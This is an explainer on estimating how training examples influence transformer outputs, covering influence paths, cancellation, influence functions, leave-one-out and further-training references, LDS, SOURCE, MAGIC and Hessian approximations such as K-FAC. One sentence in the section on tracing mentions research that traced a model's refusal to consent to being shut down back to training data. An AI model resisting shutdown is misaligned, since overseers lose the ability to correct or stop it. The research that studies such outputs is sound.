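# Approximation error in tracing the influence of training data through transformer models

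## What an influence path is and where approximation enters

Training a language model means repeatedly adjusting its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what it computes, so that it predicts the training text a little better. Training data attribution estimates how the finished model's behaviour depends on particular training examples. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) frames this as a counterfactual question about how the trained weights, and therefore the outputs, would change if someone added a copy of one example to the training set. A fuller answer would also identify the parts of the model that carry the change to the output. An exact answer would require retraining the model for every example and inspecting more routes through it than anyone could list, so researchers approximate at several separate steps.

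### The transformer as a graph

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one token position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately.

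Heads and MLPs add their outputs to the vector they receive; they do not overwrite it. *From Concepts to Components* (2025) gives this as a one-line formula for the vector $r_l$ at one token position after layer $l$:

$$r_l = r_{l-1} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} a_{l,h} + m_l$$

Here $a_{l,h}$ is the output of head $h$ and $m_l$ is the output of the MLP. The first term, $r_{l-1}$, is the skip connection, which copies the previous vector forward unchanged. The formula leaves out the rescaling that real models apply to the vector at each layer. The vector at any depth is therefore the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier components, as *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) explains. This means a head in layer 3 can affect a head in layer 20 directly, through skip connections alone.

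This makes it natural to draw the model as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output feeds another. The graph can be drawn at different levels of detail. *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses two graphs of BERT, an early transformer that fills in masked words. The coarse one has a node for each token's vector at each layer. The finer one adds nodes for attention heads and skip connections, and leaves the MLPs inside the edges. Graphs of the same model can differ in which paths exist and how much influence each one carries, so any claim about "the strongest path" holds only for a particular graph.

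### Paths, their strength and their sum

An influence path is a chain of connected nodes along which an effect passes. Every edge on the chain has a derivative: the rate at which the later node changes when the earlier one changes slightly. The strength of the path is the product of these derivatives. The total effect of one node on another is the sum of the strengths of all the paths between them, which is the ordinary chain rule of calculus. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability*, write it like this, for a starting node $v_i$ and an output $v_N$:

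$$\frac{\mathrm{d}v_N}{\mathrm{d}v_i} = \sum_{p}\ \prod_{(j,k)\in p} \frac{\mathrm{d}v_k}{\mathrm{d}v_j}$$

The sum runs over every path $p$ and the product over every edge of that path.

Du and colleagues use the function $f(x,y) = e^x + (x-y)y$ as an illustration. The input $y$ reaches the output by two paths. One goes through the subtraction and then the multiplication, with strength $-1 \times y = -y$. The other goes straight into the multiplication, with strength $x-y$. At $x=2$, $y=1$, the strengths are $-1$ and $+1$, so the total effect is zero. This is an example of cancellation, in which large positive and negative effects sum to little. Someone who looked only at the total would conclude that $y$ does not matter here.

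The same example shows a second limitation, which is that derivatives describe small changes. If $y$ goes from 1 to 2, the output falls by 1, but the total derivative predicts no change. Path methods often reduce this problem by averaging the derivatives over a series of inputs between a neutral baseline and the real input, as Lu and colleagues did for BERT.

Cancellation is common in real models too. *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* (Lu, Mardziel and colleagues, 2020) examines how an LSTM, an older type of network that processes a sentence word by word, chooses between "run" and "runs" after a phrase such as "the boys behind the tree". The plural subject pushes the model towards the correct verb. The singular noun between the subject and the verb mostly pushes the other way, along its own equivalent path. When the researchers froze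 the main path from the intervening noun at its average activity, accuracy on sentences with a singular subject and a plural intervening noun rose from 74% to 94%.

Whether effects appear to cancel also depends on how they are grouped. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (Shu, 2026), a preprint, divides the square of the summed contributions by the sum of their squares. The parts reinforce each other if this ratio is above one and cancel if it is below one. On 248 of 444 pet photographs, an image classifier's 512 channels reinforced each other on net when treated individually, but cancelled when sorted into a positively weighted and a negatively weighted group. The classifier was a convolutional network, so these figures don't transfer to language models, but the dependence on grouping follows from the arithmetic and would apply to any graph.

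### Why nobody lists all the paths

In a transformer layer where the MLP follows the attention heads, an effect at a single token position can skip both, pass through attention only, pass through the MLP only, or pass through attention and then the MLP. Each of these four routes can be followed by any route through the next layer, so the counts multiply, and twelve layers give $4^{12}$, about 17 million paths. Splitting the attention into twelve heads raises the number of routes per layer to 26 and the total to roughly $10^{17}$. Attention also moves information between positions, which multiplies the count again. For sentences of a little over ten words, Lu and colleagues counted at least $10^6$ paths in the coarse version of the BERT graphs and $10^{11}$ in the fine one.

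Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, can nonetheless compute the total effect in time proportional to the number of edges, because it adds up contributions at each node instead of handling paths one by one. The resulting sum does not show how much each path contributed. Two models can have the same gradient even if nearly all of the effect follows a single path in one and is spread over millions of paths in the other.

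A dominant path is the single path that carries the largest share of an effect, where there is one. The qualification matters. In the LSTM, the same route from the subject to the verb came out on top in every sentence type, but its share shrank quickly as sentences grew. These are the figures that Lu and colleagues report for the LSTM:

| Words between subject and verb | Number of paths | Top path's share of positive effect, singular subject | Plural subject |
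|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 47% | 33% |
| Prepositional phrase | 6,946 | 10% | 5% |
| Prepositional phrase and adverb | 41,561 | 7% | 3% |

Even 3% is over a thousand times the share each path would have if the effect were divided equally. But most of the effect still lies outside the top path, and the researchers expected it to lose its prominence in longer contexts.

The BERT results are similar. On six grammar tasks, the single path the search found for each word carried 14% to 21% of the positive influence in the finer graph. On sentiment classification, with a larger model, it carried about 1%. These figures are lower bounds on the top path's share, since the search could have missed a stronger path. A dominant path seems likely for some narrow grammatical behaviours and doubtful for more diffuse ones. Du and colleagues propose measuring this directly with the entropy of the paths'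 absolute strengths, which is lowest when one path carries all the influence and highest when all paths carry equal amounts.

Because there are so many paths, researchers often work with patterns. A pattern is a sequence of nodes that stands for every path passing through them in that order, whatever other nodes the path visits in between. For example, the pattern "subject embedding, head 5 in the last layer, output" covers many individual paths.

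### From a training example to an output

So far the starting point has been an input word. A path can also start from a training example, which is no longer present when the model runs and affects the output only through the weights. This path has four steps: the example changes the weights, the changed weights alter what attention heads and MLPs compute, the altered computations change the vectors that later layers receive, and those vectors change the output.

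To first order, the change in an output score $f$ is a sum over layers:

$$\Delta f \approx \sum_{\ell} \nabla_{\theta_\ell} f \cdot \Delta\theta_\ell$$

$\Delta\theta_\ell$ is the change that the training example caused in the weights of layer $\ell$, and $\nabla_{\theta_\ell} f$ is the sensitivity of the output to those weights. This sensitivity is a sum over all paths from layer $\ell$ to the output. A training example enters the graph at every layer, not just at the bottom as an input word does. A full trace would therefore have to estimate how much influence enters at each layer and then follow it to the output.

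Hardly any method traces the influence of training data through a model's internal components to an output. People use "tracing" for two separate activities: attributing an output to training examples, and attributing it to internal components on a given input. As an example of the first, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, took outputs such as a model's refusal to consent to being shut down and scored training sequences by their estimated effect on each output's probability. They used influence functions, which are first-order estimates of how weights and outputs would change if an example had slightly more weight in training. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) describes a typical tool for the second, the attribution graph, which replaces each MLP with a simpler model made of sparse features and then shows which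 features and connections contributed to one output on one prompt. The graph treats the model's weights as fixed and does not include training data.

Most methods called "influence path" or something similar, including those in the LSTM and BERT studies above, belong to the second group. They can show that information about whether a noun is singular or plural passed through a particular attention head, but not which training text made the head behave that way.

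Work that joins circuit discovery and training data attribution is recent. In 2023, Anthropic suggested that the two should eventually be combined, possibly through influence functions, which can localise influence to layers. In January 2026, *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) still described the influence of training data on intermediate components as "largely unexplored". Its method estimates which training examples most affect a single attention head, using a score for how well the head performs its function. It doesn't trace that influence along paths to an output. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (June 2026) connects training pairs to a simple linear model of how internal features relate to refusals. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still covers the two topics in separate chapters.

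### The approximations, in order

Tracing the full path from a training example through particular components to an output involves six approximations. The first three concern the weights, and the last three concern the computation inside the model.

1. Local linearisation of training replaces an actual retraining run with a straight-line extrapolation from the weights the model already has.
2. Simplified curvature replaces the Hessian of the training loss with respect to the weights (the matrix of second derivatives, which the extrapolation requires) with a version that is easier to compute and invert.
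3. Separation of layers replaces a matrix that covers all the weights together with one block per layer, as if weights in different layers did not interact.
4. Gradients for interventions replace the experiment of changing a component's activation and running the model again with a prediction from the local slope.
5. Greedy search replaces a ranking of all paths with a choice of the best next node, made one step at a time.
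6. Pruning replaces the full graph with the small part of it that scored highest, and treats the rest as irrelevant.

Researchers who study only internal components on a fixed input avoid the first three, and those who only rank training examples avoid the last three. Combining the two introduces errors from both, and these can compound. For example, if step 3 assigns a weight change to the wrong layer, even a flawless path search will start from the wrong place. Practical shortcuts add more error. Grosse and colleagues considered only the weights of MLP layers, so their estimates leave out an example's effect on attention-head weights. They also expected their method to miss the formation of complex circuits during training, because it describes only the neighbourhood of the final weights.

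### Wrong size and wrong path

An approximation can misjudge how large an effect is, or it can misjudge which path carries most of it. The two errors are easy to run together, and a method can make either without the other. Suppose an effect travels along three paths, with the following invented strengths:

| | Path A | Path B | Path C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True strengths | +6 | −5 | +2 | +3 |
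| First approximation | +3 | −2.5 | +1 | +1.5 |
| Second approximation | +1 | 0 | +2 | +3 |

The first approximation gets the total wrong by half but ranks the paths correctly, so the error doesn't matter to someone choosing which component to examine or modify. The second gets the total exactly right but misses the two strongest paths and makes the weakest look dominant. It is reliable only for predicting the output on this input, and only while paths A and B are undisturbed.

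Cancellation makes the second case possible on this scale. If all strengths were positive, an approximation with the right total could still assign credit to the wrong paths, but the misassigned credit could not exceed the total. With mixed signs there is no such limit, so checks on totals are weak evidence about paths. *LIG* (2026), for example, multiplies contributions through attention and the MLP, sums the products over heads, and compares the result with a measurement of the whole layer. A mismatch would prove that the decomposition is wrong somewhere, but errors in different heads could offset each other and still produce a match.

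Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, found a gap of this kind in circuits, the small sets of components said to carry out a behaviour. The circuits came from GPT-2 small, and the task was to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. With the rest of the model replaced by average activations, the circuits gave the same answer as the full model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it answered correctly, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. Because the full model answered most prompts correctly, an overall agreement score would have been high and would not have shown that the circuits omitted computations that produced the specific wrong answers.

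## Choosing the exact answer to compare against

Measuring the error in an estimated influence requires a correct answer to compare it with. Activation patching, which changes an activation and reruns the model, provides one for the half of a trace that runs through the model's components. The half that starts from training data has at least four candidates, and an estimate can closely match one but not another.

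| Reference | What it gives | Cost | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the example | Change in the output of a newly trained model | A full training run per example, often hundreds to average out chance | Whatever is particular to the model in hand |
| Training the finished model further | Difference between continuing with and without the example | A shorter run per example, repeated over many seeds | What the example contributed during the original training |
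| Differentiating through the training run | Sensitivity of the final model to the example's weight at every step that used it | A few times the cost of training, per output | Other seeds, and changes too large for a straight-line estimate |
| Inverting the exact Hessian of the training loss at the final weights | Shift in the point where the loss is lowest | Grows with the cube of the number of weights | Learning rates, order of the data, training stages, early stopping |

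### Retraining and the noise from random seeds

Leave-one-out retraining is the most literal reference. For a training set $D$, an example $z$ and an output score $f$, it gives

$$\mathrm{LOO}(z) = f\big(\theta(D \setminus z)\big) - f\big(\theta(D)\big)$$

where $\theta(D)$ stands for the weights that training on $D$ produces. The difficulty is that $D$ alone doesn't determine the weights. A random seed sets the initial weights and the order of the examples, so two runs on identical data give different models. The usual remedy is to average over many seeds on both sides.

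Averaging over seeds can take many training runs. Suppose removing an example shifts an output by 0.01 on average, while changing the seed alone spreads the output with a standard deviation of 0.1. With $n$ runs that include the example and $n$ that leave it out, the standard error of the difference is $0.1\sqrt{2/n}$. Reducing it to 0.005 takes 800 runs of each kind, and the effect is still only two standard errors from zero. The 800 runs on the full data can be reused for every example, but each example needs another 800 runs without it. Using the same seeds for both sets helps if the paired runs stay similar. If their outputs have a correlation of 0.9, 80 pairs give the same standard error.

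Averaging also changes the question. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, split the expected squared error of a prediction $\hat f$ into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f)$$

A better method can shrink only the first part. In the example above, even a perfect prediction of the average would typically miss any single new model by about 0.1. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore fix the seed and ask how that model would have turned out with different data. This removes the variance term, and one retraining run gives the exact answer for that seed, though the answer may not hold for other seeds.

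### The linear datamodelling score

Because the effect of one example is hard to measure, most evaluations remove many at once. To compute the linear datamodelling score (LDS), researchers draw random, equal-sized subsets of the training data and retrain on each, often with several seeds. They predict each model's output by adding up the estimated scores of the examples in its subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs, averaged over many test cases.

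Take four training examples, A to D, with estimated scores of +3, +1, 0 and −2, and these invented results:

| Subset kept | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Actual output | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 4 | 1 | 0.70 | 2 |
| A, C | 3 | 2 | 0.72 | 1 |
| B, D | −1 | 3 | 0.55 | 3 |
| C, D | −2 | 4 | 0.50 | 4 |

Only the top two are in the wrong order. The squared rank differences add up to 2, so the LDS is $1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{4 \times 15} = 0.8$.

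The LDS misses some errors that matter for tracing. Multiplying every estimate by a thousand doesn't change the score. Adding 5 to every estimate doesn't change it either, because all the subsets are the same size, even though this turns D from a harmful example into a helpful one. A high LDS is therefore weak evidence that the signs are right, and the signs determine whether effects cancel. The LDS also depends only on outputs, so two methods could get the same score while placing the weight changes in different layers.

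The linear datamodeling score (LDS) compares only averages across training runs. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) give a small regression problem in which removing one training point moved the average prediction most, while removing another moved it only modestly but sharply increased the spread between runs. They propose versions of the LDS that compare whole distributions.

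### Training the finished model further

Someone who downloads a model often has no access to the training code, the seed or any intermediate weights, and so can't retrain it. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, argue that the sensible question in this situation is how sensitive the finished model is to an example, not how much the example contributed. Their proposed standard is to continue training from the final weights $\theta^f$, with and without the example:

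$$a(z) = \mathbb{E}\Big[f\big(\theta^f + \Delta\theta(D \setminus z)\big) - f\big(\theta^f + \Delta\theta(D)\big)\Big]$$

The subtraction is there because most models have not fully converged and would keep changing anyway. The average is over the random order of the examples.

The researchers tested eight gradient-based methods against this standard on four tabular datasets, one image dataset and one text dataset. They left out 50 or 100 training examples one at a time and averaged over 100 seeds, for 5,000 to 10,000 runs per dataset. The simplest method ignores curvature and takes the dot product of the gradients for the training example and the output at the final weights. Its agreement with further training was among the highest at the start, then decayed as training continued. Agreement for influence functions computed with standard iterative solvers held steady or improved, but never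 reached the first-order methods' peak.

So the ranking of the methods depends on how long the extra training lasts, and Wei and colleagues leave open how long it should be. Agreement was also much lower on the image and text data than on the tabular data, which is discouraging for anyone interested in language models.

Two of their other results affect what "exact" should mean. Agreement rose as they averaged over more seeds, mostly over the first 10 or 20, so part of the apparent error was noise in the reference. An influence function that used the true Hessian of the training loss consistently matched further training less closely than one that used a common simplification of the Hessian. Both used the same approximate solver, so this isn't a clean test of the Hessian itself.

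Leaving an example out of further training can't measure the effect it had earlier in training. If the example taught the model something early on that thousands of others later reinforced, leaving it out now might change almost nothing.

### Differentiating through the training run

Each training step computes new weights from old ones, so the chain rule applies to training as well as to the model. This approach is called unrolling. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, write the effect of giving an example slightly more weight, $\epsilon$, on the final weights $\theta_T$ as

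$$\frac{\mathrm{d}\theta_T}{\mathrm{d}\epsilon} = -\sum_{k} \frac{\eta_k}{B}\,\delta_k\, J_{T-1}\cdots J_{k+1}\, g_k, \qquad J_k = I - \eta_k H_k$$

Here $\eta_k$ is the learning rate at step $k$, $B$ the number of examples per step, $\delta_k$ the number of times the example appears in that step, $g_k$ its gradient at that step, and $H_k$ the Hessian of that step's training loss with respect to the weights. The formula has the same form as the sum over paths through a model, except that the paths run through time. Each step that uses the example shifts the weights, and every later step multiplies that shift by a matrix.

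How much of the push remains depends on the curvature. If the learning rate times the curvature is 0.01 in some direction, each step keeps 99% of the push, and about 0.004% remains after 1,000 steps. If the product is 0.0001, about 90% remains after 1,000 steps. Two examples with identical gradients can therefore have very different effects if they appeared at different times, and the size of the difference depends on the directions in which they pushed.

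Plain unrolling has to store the weights from every step. As of 2024, Bae, Lin and colleagues knew of no exact use of it on a model with more than 300,000 parameters. TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, avoids storing every step's weights by dropping the matrices. At a handful of saved checkpoints, it multiplies the example's gradient by the output's gradient and the learning rate, then adds up the results. This credits an example with the immediate improvement it brought, even if later training changed that improvement. It is unclear how the total relates to the result of retraining.

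Bae, Lin and colleagues offered a compromise called SOURCE. It cuts the run into a few segments, treats the gradients and the Hessian as having constant averages within each one, and replaces the long product of matrices with one closed-form expression per segment. With a single segment the formula roughly reduces to an ordinary influence function. On FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, with half the data in each subset, the LDS came out as follows:

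| Method | Scores from one model | Averaged over ten models |
|---|---|---|
| SOURCE (three segments) | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Influence functions | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |

When the researchers stopped training after only three passes through noisy data, influence functions fell behind TracIn, while SOURCE stayed ahead of both. SOURCE also did well when training had two stages with different data, which resembles how developers build language models. Influence functions cannot separate the stages.

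MAGIC, published in April 2025, computes the derivative exactly, without the segments. It starts from one output of the finished model and works backwards through the saved training run, adding up the effect of each example's weight at each step. The result is a metagradient, a gradient taken through all of training. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out that a single metagradient gives predictions for every possible subset of the data.

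Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of the training data and retrained with the seed fixed. Their method's LDS was 0.96 for an image classifier, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. These figures aren't comparable with those for SOURCE, which come from removing half the data and averaging over seeds. The test also disadvantages existing methods, which estimate average behaviour, not the behaviour of one particular model. Still, the 0.96 result shows that the effect of removing data at random can be predicted almost perfectly once the seed is fixed.

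MAGIC computes an exact derivative, but this only approximates the effect of removing data, which is a finite change. Its predictions were less accurate when Ilyas and Engstrom removed 20% of the data instead of 1%. Each output also needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much computation as training. Training must be smooth, meaning that small changes to the data weights change the gradient only slightly, and many standard training procedures don't meet this condition. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but this leaves the earliest data out of the analysis. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) also found that whether the attributions are valid depends on the training recipe, and that the quantity MAGIC carries backwards can overflow over a full run.

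### Inverting the exact Hessian

The classical influence function needs no training history. It estimates the effect of removing $z$ from a training set of $N$ examples as

$$\Delta f \approx \frac{1}{N}\, \nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the training loss with respect to the weights and $L(z)$ is the loss on the example. For a model with 125 million weights, $H$ has about $1.6 \times 10^{16}$ entries, so practical methods approximate it. But even a perfect inverse would give the right answer only if training had reached a unique minimum of the loss. Large networks typically stop somewhere that is neither a minimum nor even stationary, as *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes, and there $H$ may have no inverse.

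Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, asked what the formula computes in practice, once researchers have replaced $H$ with a simplified version and added a small constant, the damping term $\lambda$, to make it invertible. They broke the gap between influence functions and retraining into five contributions, and showed that the estimates come much closer to a different target, the proximal Bregman response function:

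$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} D_i\big(\hat y_i(\theta), \hat y_i(\theta^f)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta^f\|^2 + \frac{\epsilon}{N} L(z, \theta)$$

$D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the model's output $\hat y_i$ on training example $i$ has moved from its current value:

$$D_i(y, y^f) = L_i(y) - L_i(y^f) - \nabla L_i(y^f)^{\top}(y - y^f)$$

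The last term removes the slope of the loss at the current output, so with $\epsilon = 0$ the finished model is already the solution, whether or not training had converged. The question is then how the finished model would change if it had to do slightly better or worse on one example while keeping its weights and its other outputs close to their current values. Grosse and colleagues adopted this interpretation for language models. It is a reasonable question about a finished model, but it differs from asking what would have happened if the example had never been in the training data.

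The answers can still coincide. Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved that the unrolled derivative converges to the influence function plus a component along directions in which the loss is flat, under conditions that include a shrinking learning rate and convergence to a local minimum. On a small regression task, the correlation between the unrolled derivative and the influence function reached about 90% late in training, and the flat component contributed almost nothing. This result is reassuring for small models trained to convergence, but it is much weaker evidence about a large model whose training stopped early.

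### Are influence functions fragile?

The choice of reference is central to a long-running dispute about whether influence functions work in modern networks. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) found in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* that the estimates were fairly accurate in small, shallow networks but often wrong in deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50, an image classifier. Accuracy depended heavily on depth, width, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and the choice of test case. Many later papers cite this as evidence that influence functions fail in modern networks.

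However, those experiments used further training from the finished model as the ground truth and, according to Wei and colleagues, neither averaged over seeds nor corrected for incomplete convergence. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the standard validation procedures and concluded that the procedures themselves may cause the observed fragility. Mlodozeniec and colleagues similarly argue that leave-one-out retraining is noisy but not invalid. A method can predict the distribution of retrained models well and still correlate poorly with individual runs. The SOURCE experiments fit this view, since all the methods scored much lower when the researchers removed only one example.

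Noise in the reference can't be the whole explanation, though. On FashionMNIST, SOURCE and influence functions were compared against the same retrained models, and SOURCE scored 0.46 while influence functions scored 0.30, so the gap must come from the estimates. Some of it seems to come from relying on one particular set of final weights, because averaging over ten models raised the score for influence functions to 0.45. The 2020 results probably overstate how badly influence functions do, but the replies don't establish that influence functions work well in large networks.

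### Which reference suits a trace through components

Averaging over seeds makes sense for outputs, which mean the same thing in every model, but not for components. Swapping two attention heads in a layer, along with all their weights, leaves the model's function unchanged, so head 5 in one run need not correspond to head 5 in another. Retraining with fresh seeds can therefore show that an example affects an output, but not which head the effect passed through.

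Tracing influence through named components requires a reference tied to one model, which can come from retraining with the same seed, further training, or unrolling. Retraining with the same seed works only if the new model stays close enough to the original for its attention heads to keep their roles.

The direction of the calculation matters too. MAGIC works backwards from one output to all the training examples, whereas a trace needs the change that one example caused in all the weights. Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe a forward version of unrolling that computes this. It carries a running estimate of the weight change $r_t$ alongside ordinary training:

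$$r_{t+1} = (I - \eta_t H_t)\, r_t + \frac{\eta_t}{B}\,\delta_t\, g_t$$

This is the effect of giving the example less weight, which is why the sign is plus. The calculation needs no stored history, and the final $r_T$ can be split by layer. But it requires a separate pass through training for each example, and the researchers demonstrated it only on small networks.

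## Estimating how a training example moves the weights

Influence functions estimate the same weight change as forward unrolling, but use only the final weights, which makes them feasible to compute for models with billions of parameters. The exact formula requires the full Hessian of the training loss with respect to the weights. Researchers simplify this matrix in several steps, each of which discards some information.

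### Deriving the influence function

Training on $N$ examples aims to minimise the average loss:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i, \theta)$$

Suppose training has reached the minimum, at weights $\theta^*$. Give one example $z$ some extra weight $\epsilon$ and ask where the minimum moves:

$$r(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta\ J(\theta) + \frac{\epsilon}{N} L(z, \theta)$$

Setting $\epsilon = -1$ removes the example, and $\epsilon = 1$ adds a second copy. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every value of $\epsilon$

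$$\nabla J\big(r(\epsilon)\big) + \frac{\epsilon}{N}\nabla L\big(z, r(\epsilon)\big) = 0$$

Differentiating this condition with respect to $\epsilon$ gives

$$\Big(\nabla^2 J + \frac{\epsilon}{N}\nabla^2 L(z)\Big)\frac{\mathrm{d}r}{\mathrm{d}\epsilon} + \frac{1}{N}\nabla L(z) = 0$$

At $\epsilon = 0$ the second term in the brackets vanishes. What remains there is $H$, the Hessian of the training loss at the final weights, so

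$$\frac{\mathrm{d}r}{\mathrm{d}\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0} = -\frac{1}{N}H^{-1}\nabla L(z, \theta^*)$$

Following this straight line to $\epsilon = -1$ gives the estimated weight change from removing the example, and the chain rule carries it to an output score $f$:

$$\Delta\theta \approx \frac{1}{N}H^{-1}\nabla L(z), \qquad \Delta f \approx \frac{1}{N}\nabla f^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$$

The gradient $\nabla L(z)$ determines the direction in which the example alone would move the weights. The inverse Hessian accounts for the effect of all the other examples, so the weights barely move in directions where the training loss curves steeply and move far in directions where it is nearly flat.

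A model with a single weight illustrates the error. If it is fitted to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6, with half the squared difference as the loss, the best weight is their mean, 3. The second derivative of the loss is 1 and the gradient for the example 6 is $3 - 6 = -3$, so the formula predicts that removing this example will change the weight by $-0.75$. The true change is $-1$, since the mean of the other three numbers is 2. The prediction is too small because the formula still includes the removed example's contribution to the curvature, which is the term that vanished at $\epsilon = 0$. With a thousand examples instead of four, the shortfall would be 0.1% of the true change instead of 25%.

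The formula for $\Delta f$ can be computed in two orders. To find the training examples behind one output, one computes $\nabla f^{\top}H^{-1}$ once and takes its dot product with the gradient of every candidate example. To trace one example's effect into the model's components, one needs $H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$ itself, which has one entry for every weight. This vector is more sensitive to errors in the Hessian than a single score is, because errors in different entries can't offset each other as they can in the dot product.

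### Replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix

The Hessian of the training loss combines two kinds of curvature. One comes from the loss, which is a curved function of the model's outputs. The other comes from the network, whose outputs are a curved function of its weights. Write $J_i$ for the matrix of derivatives of the outputs $u_i$ on example $i$ with respect to the weights, $H^{(u)}_i$ for the Hessian of the loss with respect to those outputs, and $g_{i,k}$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to output $k$. Then

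$$H = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i J_i^{\top} H^{(u)}_i J_i}_{G} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\sum_k g_{i,k}\,\nabla^2_\theta u_{i,k}}_{R}$$

Using the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ in place of $H$ discards $R$, the curvature of the network. For the usual losses, $G$ has no negative curvature, so adding the damping term $\lambda$ to its diagonal makes it invertible.

*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) describes when the discarded term $R$ is small. If the model already predicts every training example almost perfectly, the gradients $g_{i,k}$ are close to zero, and so is $R$. $R$ can also be small in very wide networks, which can behave almost linearly in their weights during training. In networks with piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU, $R$ is zero within each layer, though it can be non-zero between layers. Switching to Gauss-Newton therefore adds no further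 error for a method that already drops the between-layer terms. This guarantee doesn't extend to transformers, because attention contains smooth nonlinearities.

Damping also has the drawback of shrinking the estimated weight change. In a direction with curvature $\sigma$, the undamped estimate scales the gradient by $1/\sigma$ and the damped one by $1/(\sigma+\lambda)$. For EK-FAC, Grosse and colleagues set $\lambda$ to a tenth of the average curvature in each layer. In a direction with one hundredth of the average curvature, the estimated weight change is then one eleventh of its undamped size.

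### Separating the layers

Even $G$ has as many rows and columns as the model has weights. The block-diagonal approximation keeps one block for each layer, or for each weight matrix, and sets everything else to zero:

$$G \approx \mathrm{diag}(G_1, \dots, G_L), \qquad G^{-1} \approx \mathrm{diag}(G_1^{-1}, \dots, G_L^{-1})$$

This replaces one impossible inversion with many smaller ones. The discarded part consists of the blocks that link different layers:

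$$G_{jk} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i J_{i,j}^{\top} H^{(u)}_i J_{i,k}$$

These blocks are large when changes to layers $j$ and $k$ affect the outputs in similar ways. An adjustment to one layer can then make up for an adjustment to the other, and separate inversions do not account for this. The effect on each layer's apparent influence is serious enough to need separate discussion.

Hong and colleagues cite theoretical analyses of randomly initialised networks with at most one hidden layer, in which the cross-layer terms shrink relative to the rest as the number of output classes grows. This would suggest small cross-layer terms in language models, which have one output class for every token in the vocabulary, if the result extended to deep, trained networks. In their own trained networks, however, Hong and colleagues found that cross-layer curvature grew strongly with depth.

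### K-FAC and EK-FAC

A single layer's block can still be too large to store. A weight matrix with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs contains a million weights, so its block has $10^{12}$ entries. K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, exploits the fact that the gradient for each weight is a product of two numbers: the activation entering the weight and the gradient at the output it feeds. With $a$ for the vector of incoming activations and $s$ for the vector of output gradients, the exact block and K-FAC's version are

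$$G_\ell = \mathbb{E}\big[aa^{\top} \otimes ss^{\top}\big] \ \approx\ \mathbb{E}\big[aa^{\top}\big] \otimes \mathbb{E}\big[ss^{\top}\big] = A \otimes S$$

The symbol $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of the first matrix by the whole of the second. K-FAC stores only $A$ and $S$, about two million entries in this example, and inverts them separately. (The gradients in $s$ use labels sampled from the model's own predictions, usually one per input, which adds a little noise.)

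K-FAC discards the correlation between activations and gradients. Suppose the input $a$ to one weight is 2 on half the examples and 0 on the rest, and the gradient $s$ at its output is also 2 on half and 0 on the rest. The true curvature is the average of $a^2s^2$, which is 8 if both are nonzero on the same examples and 0 if they are nonzero on different ones. K-FAC multiplies the average of $a^2$ by the average of $s^2$ and gets $2 \times 2 = 4$ in both cases.

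EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, repairs part of this. It takes from K-FAC a set of perpendicular directions in weight space, the eigenvectors of $A \otimes S$, and measures the average squared gradient along each one:

$$G_\ell \approx Q\Lambda Q^{\top}, \qquad Q = Q_A \otimes Q_S, \qquad \Lambda_{ii} = \mathbb{E}\big[(Q^{\top}g_\ell)_i^2\big]$$

$Q_A$ and $Q_S$ hold the eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$, and $g_\ell$ is the gradient for the layer's weights. For the single weight above, EK-FAC gives the correct values of 8 and 0. In a real layer, EK-FAC uses the same directions as K-FAC, which are usually somewhat wrong. Both methods discard any curvature that links one direction to another, but K-FAC also gets the amount of curvature along each direction wrong.

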